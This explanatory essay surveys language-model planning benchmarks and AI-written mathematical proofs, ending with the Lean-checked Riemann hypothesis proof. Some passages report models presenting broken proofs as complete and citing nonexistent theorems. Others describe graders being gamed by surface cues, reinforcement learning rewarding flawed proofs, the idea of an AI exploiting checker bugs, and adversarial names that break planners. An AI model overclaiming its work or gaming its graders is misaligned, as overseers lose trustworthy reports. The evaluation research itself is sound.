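Some names may hurt planning more than random strings do. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Zhu, 2026) used one language model to search for names that make another model fail. These names lowered planning performance by more than 70% in some cases, even for systems designed to plan robustly. The affected models still showed some understanding of the domain but reasoned much worse about it. Classical planners don't have this weakness. Because the search looks for bad names, the result is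 close to a worst case, and ordinary unfamiliar names should lower performance less.

Models also do less well on tests of the separate skills behind planning. In *ACPBench Hard*, Kokel (2026) found that, with a few exceptions, models scored below 65% on tasks such as identifying which actions are possible in a given state. These scores are consistent with the long valid plans, because a model can write a valid plan by finding one suitable action at each step, without knowing all the others. However, a model that overlooks possible actions could miss plans that a systematic search would find.

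### Shortest plans, time and fuel

Corrêa and colleagues tested only satisficing planning, and the models they tested may return an invalid plan or none. A classical planner can prove that no plan exists by searching every reachable state without finding one, but a language model's failure to find a plan doesn't prove this.

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could find the shortest plans for Blocksworld tasks in which it had to dig certain blocks out of tall towers and stack them. In one task with 50 blocks, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16. Removing each of these ten blocks takes two actions, unstacking it and putting it down, and moving block 3 takes two more, so the shortest plan has 22 actions.

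According to the paper's abstract, the model reached the shortest plan length with "near-perfect precision", and some of its optimal plans involved more than 100 goal blocks. The detailed results are weaker. On tasks with one goal block per tower, Gemini 3 Pro solved about 58%, and only 21% with a shortest plan. With two goal blocks per tower, it solved about as many tasks, but only 10% optimally, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

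These tasks also avoid the deadlocks that make shortest plans hard to find in Blocksworld. With one goal block per tower, the planner never has to choose which block to move aside first, and Bohnet and colleagues calculate the minimum plan length with a short formula. The classical planners did worse than Gemini here, but the optimal planner had only 60 seconds per task, and neither it nor LAMA had the formula. The experiment shows that a model can find and follow an efficient procedure over many steps, but it does not show how well models do when the shortest plan requires real search.

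A language model can help find guaranteed shortest plans without writing them itself. A* search returns a shortest plan if it has an admissible heuristic, which is a rule that estimates the number of steps left to the goal and never overestimates it. In *LeanPlan* (2026), a language model writes both the heuristic and a proof that it is admissible. The guarantee comes from the search algorithm and the proof, so it holds however unreliable the model is.

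Temporal planning adds actions that take time and may overlap, and numeric planning adds quantities such as fuel. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of frontier models on PDDL tasks of either kind. The nearest evidence comes from planning space missions, where satellites must share ground stations and photograph targets as they pass over. Voss (2026), in *AstroReason-Bench Exposes LLM Gaps in Space Planning*, reports that language model agents "substantially underperform specialized solvers" on such tasks. The agents lost track of constraints over long schedules, and their plans departed from orbital mechanics. The benchmark dates from January 2026, so the result does not cover models released since.

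### Letting a planner do the search

People rarely describe their problems in PDDL. A model can plan directly from ordinary language, or it can translate the description into PDDL and leave the search to a classical planner. Translation requires less searching by the model, but the planner solves exactly the task in the file. If the model leaves out a rule, the planner may return a valid plan for the wrong task, just as Lean will accept a proof of a statement that its author formalized incorrectly.

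Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, built a system that looks for such mistakes:

1. A language model receives a description of the task in English, along with the names of the actions, and writes the PDDL files.
2. VAL checks the syntax, and the planning system Fast Downward looks for a plan. Any errors go back to the model.
3. A separate call to a language model compares the plan with the English description, without seeing the PDDL, and points out steps that break a rule.
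4. The first model decides what to fix and which tool to use next, for up to 50 rounds.

A simulator then runs the final plan under rules that the system has never seen. Laule and colleagues tested 106 tasks in four domains, all with the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash:

| Method | Elevator | Tower of Hanoi | Ring and Peg | Satellite | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 90% | 75% | 93% | 94% | 89.6% |
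| Direct planning with a chain of thought | 90% | 60% | 97% | 56% | 74.5% |
| NL2Plan, an earlier system that writes PDDL | 70% | 40% | 33% | 44% | 45.3% |

PDDLCoder gained most in Satellite, while direct planning was slightly better in Ring and Peg, a new domain in which a robot sorts colored rings. The domain's description omits the rule that a ring cannot move while another lies on top of it. Without the plan check in step 3, PDDLCoder's success in this domain fell from 93% to 40%. Direct planning solved no task with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved the largest task in the test.

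Laule and colleagues ran each method only once per task, so they cannot say how much the scores vary between runs. PDDLCoder also wrote more than four times as many tokens as direct planning and read about 70 times as many. *SokoBench* (2026) had reasoning models write Sokoban tasks in PDDL for a planner, and likewise found this considerably slower than letting the models reason alone. The quality of the model matters even more than the method. PDDLCoder solved 61% of the tasks with Gemma 4 31B, another open model, and none with Llama 4 Scout.

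Specialized training can make up for a model's small size. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write PDDL task files. They then compared this model, paired with a planner, with larger models that planned directly. The Blocksworld column uses the 600 disguised tasks from PlanBench.

| System | Disguised Blocksworld | Logistics | Zenotravel (air travel) |
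|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B with a planner | 87.3% | 78.0% | 99.0% |
| GLM-5 | 82.0% | 23.2% | 75.8% |
| Claude 4.6 | 60.5% | 56.1% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.3% | 56.8% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2% | 42.3% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 22.4% | 33.7% |

GPT-5.2's score on disguised Blocksworld is suspiciously low. The older o1-preview solved more than half of the Mystery tasks in 2024, and GPT-5 solved 12 of Corrêa and colleagues' much larger ones. The paper does not state GPT-5.2's settings, so the model may have run with little or no reasoning. The paper's definition of planner success also favors the trained model. It counts any PDDL file that a planner can solve, even one that misdescribes the task, and omits unreadable files from the calculation.

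Most of the small model's ability came from its training examples. In a broader test on 13 domains, training raised the planner's success rate from 9.7% to 80.1%, while letting the model repair its files using the planner's feedback added only 0.6 percentage points. Before training, 76% of the model's files had valid syntax. The usual problem was that a valid file left something out, such as the road between two cities, so no plan could reach the goal.

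Translating a task into PDDL can also get harder as the task grows. In the Blocksworld tests where Gemini 3 Flash translated every task correctly, the English text described the blocks one by one, much as PDDL does. People often describe large problems in a sentence, for example by saying that the even-numbered blocks out of 10,000 form a single stack, while the PDDL version has tens of thousands of lines. Jiang and colleagues, who ran those tests, also wrote short descriptions of this kind in four domains. As the tasks grew, even the strongest models' accuracy at writing the PDDL fell by more than half in some cases, and sometimes to zero.

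They then asked the models for a short Python program that prints the PDDL. The program stays about the same length however many blocks there are, and the strongest models stayed accurate at every size in the benchmark, up to 100 blocks, floors, locations or children. In the elevator and sandwich domains, DeepSeek V4 Flash also used fewer reasoning tokens this way, and the number hardly grew with task size. Direct planning from the same short descriptions almost always failed.

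As in those Blocksworld tests, the scores measure only translation, and a planner would still have to solve each file. Direct planning can also succeed at sizes where the researchers saw it mostly fail. Gemini 3 Flash solved at most 20% of their 30-block tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of Corrêa and colleagues' 45 Blocksworld tasks, the largest of which had 477 blocks. The stronger model, the PDDL input or a larger allowance for reasoning could each explain the difference, and no published test seems to have separated their effects.

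## Written proofs graded by experts

A validator can check whether a plan works, but no program can reliably check a proof written in prose. Researchers therefore recruit people, mostly former contestants in mathematical olympiads, to grade the proofs that language models write. Most of the problems also come from olympiads.

### A right answer with a broken proof

Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer. A problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) shows what this misses. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i things from n. The problem asks for which positive integers k the sum C(n, 0)ᵏ + C(n, 1)ᵏ + … + C(n, n)ᵏ is a multiple of n + 1 for every positive integer n. The answer is every even k, and here is an argument that reaches it:

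1. Odd k fail at n = 2. The sum is 1 + 2ᵏ + 1, and for odd k it leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3.
2. Now let k be even. C(n, i) is the product n × (n − 1) × … × (n − i + 1) divided by 1 × 2 × … × i.
3. If only remainders on division by n + 1 matter, n is the same as −1, n − 1 is the same as −2, and so on. Apart from its sign, the top of the fraction is therefore the same as the bottom. They cancel, which leaves 1 or −1.
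4. Since k is even, C(n, i)ᵏ leaves remainder 1. The sum has n + 1 such terms, so it is a multiple of n + 1.

Step 3 is wrong because, when working with remainders, cancelling is safe only if the number cancelled has no factor in common with n + 1. Take n = 5 and i = 2, where the fraction is 20/2. Both 20 and 2 leave remainder 2 when divided by 6, so cancelling would give 1, but 20/2 is 10, which leaves remainder 4. For k = 2 the sum is 252, or 6 × 42, so the conclusion still holds in this case. The argument proves the result only when n + 1 is prime.

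A careless grader could easily give this full marks, because the answer is correct, the first step is sound, and the rest is short and neat. Trying small cases doesn't help much, because every term does leave remainder 1 for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

### The 2025 US olympiad

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave all six USAMO problems to 11 reasoning models, starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried each problem four times. The olympiad publishes no official marking scheme, so the researchers wrote one for each problem, based on solutions they had checked from an online forum. Two judges independently marked every solution from 0 to 7, as is done for human contestants.

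The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had the best average score, 12.6 out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven models scored 2.0 or less. On the problem about sums, no model averaged more than 0.3 points. Even the top scores may be slightly inflated, because three of the four leading models, all but Gemini 2.5 Pro, became available only after the problems were public.

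The judges recorded the first serious mistake in each failed solution, most often faulty logic. Claude 3.7, for example, proved a claim for one index and then used it for all indices. Other solutions rested on unproved assumptions or lacked a workable approach. Several models dismissed crucial steps as "trivial", and Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the judges could not find. Algebra and arithmetic were mostly correct.

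Models also tended to generalize from a few small cases without proof. This works when only the final answer is graded, as it was when developers trained most of these models. Petrov and colleagues thought this training also led models to box "final answers" to problems that had none. On the problem about sums, the model QwQ correctly found that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but then boxed only the number 2.

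People who fail to solve an olympiad problem usually know it, but the models nearly always presented their solutions as complete. The notable exceptions were two attempts where o3 acknowledged having no rigorous proof.

### From 35 points to 42

Four months later, two companies announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for students under 20, who attempt six problems over two 4.5-hour sessions. Google DeepMind (2025) earned 35 of 42 points with a version of Gemini Deep Think that worked entirely in ordinary language, and the IMO's president confirmed the score. A year earlier, experts had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean for DeepMind's systems, and the computation took two to three days.

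OpenAI's experimental model also scored 35, and only 26 of the 630 students did better. According to Scientific American, the model had the same time limit as the students and no tools or internet access, and three former IMO medalists graded its proofs. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said the company declined an invitation to a Lean version of the contest because it was working on general reasoning in natural language.

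Publicly available models did worse on the same problems, scoring under 40% according to *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* nevertheless argues that the gold medals were not very surprising. Its author had already judged in March that models such as o3-mini had much of what they needed to solve many of the USAMO problems, and that small improvements might be enough.

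In July 2026, two Chinese companies reported perfect scores of 42 on the IMO. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* identifies the systems as Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0, a language model from Xiaohongshu (RedNote). Xiaohongshu says it received the problems after the students had finished, nobody helped the model, and the IMO's organizers graded the proofs. Seven of the 666 students also scored 42. The investor Deedy Das then reported that four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, had each scored 42 in a private test.

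Axiom's prover is the clearest case of a system that competes in Lean. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the prover solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 Putnam exam, an American contest for undergraduates, eight of them within the exam time.

Cheap models have also reached the gold range, though the evidence is weaker. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points on the 2026 problems, one more than a gold medal required. Two language models graded the proofs without knowing which model had written each one. If they were too generous by two points in total, the correct score would be below the gold threshold.

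### Five thousand graded proofs

An olympiad has only six problems. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger sample of 5,062 proofs of 1,010 competition problems, all written by models from the first half of 2025. Over four weeks, thirteen judges, each a former IMO contestant or a finalist in a national selection, labeled the proofs correct or incorrect and gave reasons. They could abstain when a proof was too convoluted or outside their expertise. For most of the project, they also saw o4-mini's list of possible flaws in each proof, but not a verdict from the model.

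Two judges read about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², so p is about 5%. Most disagreements came from one judge overlooking an error in a proof. If some errors are hidden well enough that both judges tend to miss them, the judges' true error rate is higher than 5%.

Overall, 43% of the proofs were correct. This is a poor measure of the models' ability, because the researchers chose competitions on which they expected the models to succeed about half the time. On 112 problems with a definite final answer, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro found the correct answer about equally often. When the judges also required a valid proof, Gemini's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

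The models acknowledged failure hardly more often than in the USAMO study. They did so in 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote 109 of those 114.

Dekoninck and colleagues then had o4-mini write eight proofs for each problem and choose one itself. A proof picked at random was correct 26% of the time. This rose to 36% when o4-mini marked each proof separately and took one with the best mark, and to 47% when it compared the proofs in pairs in a tournament and took the overall winner. Accuracy stopped rising after about five proofs with separate marks but kept rising with the tournament. A likely reason is that separate marks often tie. If o4-mini accepts three proofs and two are flawed, the marks give it no way to choose among them, but a direct comparison may show which is better.

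The gain shows that o4-mini could often recognize a good proof among its own attempts, even though it wrote one only a quarter of the time. The method cannot help when all eight proofs are wrong.

### How a model grades a proof

Experts are too slow and expensive to read every proof, so researchers have tried to replace them with language models. In an early attempt, Petrov and colleagues gave o3-mini a marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of good grading, then asked it to mark the USAMO solutions. It gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 from the experts. The newer o4-mini's scores were closer to the experts', but it favored solutions by OpenAI's models.

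A model grader receives the problem and the proof, usually along with some of the following:

- A **reference solution** is a correct proof to compare against. It can mislead a grader when the proof takes a different route.
- A **marking scheme** says which steps earn points and which faults lose them. One scheme for another 2025 USAMO problem gives 1, 2, 2 and 2 points for four stages of the proof. It allows at most 5 points if the final lemma is flawed, and none for merely stating theorems.
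- **Instructions on strictness** tell the grader what to do when a proof departs from the scheme. A strict grader penalizes any departure, while a flexible one gives equal credit to a valid alternative.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this material helps. Experts marked 435 proofs by three models on a scale from 0 to 7, and several language models marked proofs of the same kind with different amounts of help. The table gives each grader's average distance from the experts' mark, with its average bias in brackets. A positive bias means the grader was too generous.

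| Grader | Problem and proof only | With a marking scheme |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.07 (−0.38) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.02 (−0.18) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.14 (+0.15) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 1.30 (+0.42) |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 1.83 (+1.00) |

Without a marking scheme, every grader was too generous. A reference solution alone helped much less than a scheme, and barely helped DeepSeek-R1. The best system, ProofGrader, used both and combined several independent marks, which reduced its average error to 0.93 points. For comparison, when more than one expert marked a proof, their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. A language model also wrote the marking schemes, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable.

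ProofGrader was also good at choosing the best of several proofs. The proofs it chose from 16 for each problem had an average mark of 4.14, compared with 2.48 for those chosen by a grader that only labelled proofs "correct" or "incorrect". Always choosing the best proof would have given an average of 4.62.

Dekoninck and colleagues had models judge whether proofs were right or wrong. With a majority vote of five, GPT-5 matched the human labels 90.8% of the time, about as often as two human judges agreed with each other. Most models judged their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. For example, o3 judged 77% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of other models' proofs.

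In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) showed that part of this accuracy may come from clues unrelated to validity. They wrote a crude rule that calls a proof correct only if it contains a line of three dashes and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". It works because models often fail at geometry, and because the OpenAI models, which wrote more correct proofs than others, often separate sections with dashes. The rule got 65% of the labels right, more than GPT-4.1, but a grader that rejected everything would score 64%, since only 36% of the test proofs were correct. A tiny classifier, which is unlikely to have followed any of the arguments, reached 75% after being trained on numerical summaries of the texts.

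The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Mahdavi and colleagues had the open model Qwen3-30B judge 204 proofs from 2025 competitions. With a general prompt, it accepted nearly every valid proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were valid. A stricter prompt raised that share to 58%, but the model then rejected 13% of the valid proofs.

More recent models still fall short of experts at grading proofs with deliberately planted errors. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems and added mistakes, each matched to a deduction in the marking scheme. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical marks and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalizes large disagreements most. Two experts reached 0.76 with each other. No model reached 0.70 when given the marking scheme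 and a reference solution, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. Gemini 3 Pro, given both, scored only 0.45 even when its most common mark from 16 attempts was used, and it was too generous by 1.4 points.

They improved Gemini's score to 0.63 with a different procedure. The model first argues for each mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair those marks are, concentrating on the promising ones. The test has only 48 solutions, so its exact figures are uncertain, and planted errors may be harder to spot than the ones models make unprompted. But planted errors are still a fair test of whether a grader notices something like the illegal cancellation in the proof about sums.

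### When the grader becomes the teacher

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and for proofs the reward can come from a model grader. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, used this method to train a model with only 4 billion weights to write olympiad proofs in plain text:

1. They collected about 5,000 olympiad problems and had Gemini 3 Pro write a marking scheme for each.
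2. They trained the small model on 7,500 proofs by DeepSeek-Math-V2, a specialized model about 170 times its size, so that it learned what a proof looks like.
3. The small model then wrote 16 proofs of each problem, and the open model GPT-OSS-20B marked them from 0 to 7.
4. The training algorithm made proofs with above-average marks more likely and the others less likely.

A model learns nothing from right-or-wrong rewards when every attempt fails. Partial credit eases this problem, because an algorithm given four failed proofs with marks of 0, 1, 1 and 4 can still reinforce the best one. Grading speed also matters, because each training batch contained 1,024 proofs. Thirteen judges took four weeks to grade the Open Proof Corpus, which would fill about five such batches. Qu and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-20B over a larger grader because it was faster and nearly as good.

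QED-Nano scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems. With added software that let it reason for up to 2 million tokens per problem, it scored 57%, close to Gemini 3 Pro's score.

Training rewards whatever the grader scores highly, even if the proof is wrong. Suppose the grader overlooks the illegal cancellation and gives the flawed proof 7 points. Another attempt proves the result only when n + 1 is prime, is explicit that the other cases are missing, and gets 3. The algorithm then makes the flawed proof more likely and the openly incomplete one less likely. After many rounds, the model writes confident proofs with the kinds of gaps this grader misses.

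Mahdavi and colleagues found a related problem when they trained the grader itself. They rewarded Qwen3-30B for agreeing with the human labels in the Open Proof Corpus. With one prompt, the share of valid proofs among those it accepted rose from 23% to 54%. On a set of solutions to problems with numerical answers, half of them correct, the share of correct answers among the solutions it accepted rose only from 60% to 63%, which could be chance. They suspect that the grader had learned to spot surface signs of a bad proof, such as missing justifications, without getting better at the mathematics. A model trained to score well with such a grader could raise its marks by adding justifications that look right.

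Qu and colleagues guard against this with grading schemes that list claims that earn no credit and errors that limit the score. QED-Nano's benchmark scores rose along with its training reward, which suggests real progress unless the graders miss the same errors. The surest test is to have experts grade a sample of the trained model's proofs and see whether their scores rise as fast as the reward.

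### What a contest can show

A new olympiad is a good test of whether a model can write a complete proof of a problem it has not seen. The perfect scores of 2026 show that some models can do this as well as the best students. However, an olympiad is of little use for comparing the strongest systems when they all score the maximum of 42.

Olympiad problems are also chosen to be solvable. Organizers know a solution before they set a problem, and other solutions soon appear. Evan Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, which collects solutions from the organizers, the community and Chen himself, is dated July 17, three days before the contest closed. A contestant can assume that the statement is true, that school mathematics and some standard techniques will be enough, and that a proof can be completed in an afternoon. A researcher often has none of these assurances. Because the sessions are short,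 the contest doesn't test work that takes weeks. Comparing models with students by time is also unfair, since a company can run many copies of a model at once.

Models may have trained on older problems and their published solutions, and *MathArena* found signs of this for most leading models on the 2024 AIME. In Ma and colleagues' data, all three models scored lower on problems released after their training data ended. They may have memorized solutions to the earlier problems, or the later problems may have been harder. A new contest rules out memorized solutions, but models may still know the techniques from training, as students do from years of practice.

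Research-style problems have proved harder. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that in June 2026, a month before the perfect IMO scores, the best model solved 6 of 10 problems in First Proof, a set no model had seen before. The marking was in one respect more lenient than an olympiad's. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* explains that a proof passed if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, much as a journal accepts a paper with small revisions, and that some proofs were still borderline.

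## Research proofs made with AI

Unlike an olympiad contestant, a researcher may spend years trying to prove a false statement. Nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis was true until November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, ζ(s). For any s greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, and a standard method extends the function to every complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero lies on the critical line, the vertical line of numbers with real part 1/2.

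The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the connection by imagining that each integer x is prime with probability 1/ln x, which gives an estimate of the number of primes up to n. If the hypothesis holds, this estimate is off by little more than √n. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the estimate is off by about 38,000, while √n is a million.

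Most of what is known about the collaboration comes from Alpöge. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes his account. The search began in a simpler mathematical setting, and he steered it toward another where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes Alpöge's announcement, in which he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". It adds that the result, unlike other recent AI proofs, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model.

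*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into an estimate, which contains nearly all the difficulty, and two well-understood steps. The estimate is that a certain sum over primes stays below roughly √x throughout some very long ranges of x, which can start as far out as one likes. Proving it draws on several advanced areas of number theory. The first of the other two steps uses analysis to show that a zero to the right of the critical line would contradict this bound. The second uses a mirror symmetry of the zeta function to rule out nontrivial zeros to the left of the line.

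Alpöge published a four-page announcement and a proof in Lean about 17 million lines long, but no full written proof. He explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Experts could not understand the sketch in the announcement, and one told Quanta Magazine that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

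### Checking 17 million lines

Computers checked the code in a day. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take a person about 590 days. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had recently set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). On November 21, the communities of Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, answered all four in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

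1. The formal statement is correct. It is Mathlib's own definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
3. The code proves that statement. A library this large could contain a redefined symbol that makes the final theorem only look like the Riemann hypothesis. The community therefore wrote the statement in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that the library proves exactly that.
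4. The proof is valid. Lean's official checker and several independent ones accepted every step.

Several checkers were necessary because any one might have a bug. Aaronson notes that past bugs in Lean allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and thinks that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining problems to prove something false. A proof that relied on a bug in one checker would probably fail in another written separately in a different programming language. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. The communities ran these checks on an export of the proof that cannot execute code, because Lean files can run programs while they compile, and those programs might interfere with the check.

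Lean also lets an author declare any statement an axiom, so a proof could simply assume its conclusion. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took 28 minutes to go through the whole proof on a large computer, and another took just over three minutes.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems. The compact edition is about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original's 17 million, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Rubinstein ran six checkers on the new proof, and all six accepted it. Most of the original lines were therefore unnecessary, though even the compact Lean version is still far from something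 a number theorist can read for the ideas.

### What a checker cannot settle

No checker can detect that a coded statement differs from the intended theorem. Buzzard's example is a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

That slip would soon be noticed, because it makes the statement false and no valid proof of it exists. A slip that makes a statement weaker than intended is more dangerous, because the weaker statement may have a valid proof.

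Alpöge's proof requires someone to read only about twenty lines. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the clauses one at a time to show what each does. In Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, every s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part 1/2, except possibly the negative even numbers and 1. Without the clause about even numbers, the statement is false, because −2 is a zero.

The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll's definition involves 1/(1 − s), and Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so Mathlib's zeta function has a value of about −0.977 at 1. Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis lacked the clause excluding 1, which Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed. The clause makes no difference because the arbitrary value isn't 0, but if it had been, the formal hypothesis would have been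 trivially false without the clause.

"riemannZeta" in the statement could also have referred to the wrong function. Mathlib contains proofs that its function equals the infinite sum wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is complex differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, apart from its value at 1, so nobody has to trust the definition.

Alpöge's library also proves the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. The formal statements of this hypothesis come from the library itself, so they had not received the same scrutiny in advance. Rubinstein has published an explanation of why they express the hypothesis correctly. Sutherland points out that "generalized Riemann hypothesis" here covers only Dirichlet L-functions, although the name often refers to a wider family.

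Other AI releases have had larger mismatches. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of these cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily think it did.

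The written proof and the Lean proof can also be different arguments for the same theorem. According to Torres, a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen shows that this happened with OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Lean check then supports the theorem but not the written argument.

### Two proofs that people worked through

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Aaronson, it shows that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function lies within 3/8 of the critical line, so its real part is at most 7/8. Before that, mathematicians could not exclude zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says that most consequences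 of the full hypothesis follow from this result.

Experts had worked through the argument within two weeks. It connects existing concepts in unexpected ways, although mathematicians had long thought such a proof would need new ones. Alexander Dunn, who developed some of its techniques with Radziwiłł, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It was probably easier to understand because the people best placed to read it already knew those ideas.

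Khanna, Putterman and Song's November paper on minimum spanning trees is closer to ordinary research. A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network using links with the lowest possible total weight. The paper solves a decades-old open problem by giving an algorithm that finds one without making random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the three computer scientists wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They verified, simplified and clarified the proof.

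Here three people vouch for an argument that they understand, as mathematicians normally do when they publish a paper. With Alpöge's proof, people gained confidence from the checkers before they understood the argument, and they still don't fully understand it. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. As of November 22, the guide reduced the central estimate to thirteen hypotheses and proved none of them outright.

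### Errors in human proofs

Long proofs written by people can also have gaps. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. A5, the set of 60 rearrangements used to test small transformers, is one of these blocks. The proof of the classification is about 15,000 pages long and has many authors. Mathematicians announced it complete in the early 1980s, but one case still had a gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed in 2004.

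In October 2026, Axiom Math announced a Lean version of the Enormous Theorem's proof in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote it in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Experts had relied on those arguments for decades without finding every mistake, so human review of a very long proof is not perfectly reliable.

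The formal version has a different weak point: its final statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. In mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of these groups carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and the agents could not have proved it. But if a definition were so broad that it included groups that don't exist, the theorem would be weaker and still true. Someone therefore has to read the definitions, which is far less work than reading 15,000 pages.

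### Counterexamples and proofs

Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, noticed in August that almost all the famous problems language models had solved were solved with counterexamples. He asked whether models are especially good at finding them. This table adds some later results:

| Result (2026) | What the model had to show |
|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture, May | Points can form more pairs exactly one unit apart than Paul Erdős conjectured |
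| Jacobian conjecture, July | Some polynomial map violates the conjecture |
| Non-sofic group, August | Some group lacks a property that every group might have had |
| Multicolor Ramsey numbers, August | Very large networks can be colored without a triangle of a single color |
| Navier–Stokes equations, September | Some fluid flow starts smooth and breaks down |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis, October | No nontrivial zero is more than 3/8 from the critical line |
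| VP ≠ VNP, November | No small algebraic circuits compute certain polynomials |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | No nontrivial zero is off the critical line |

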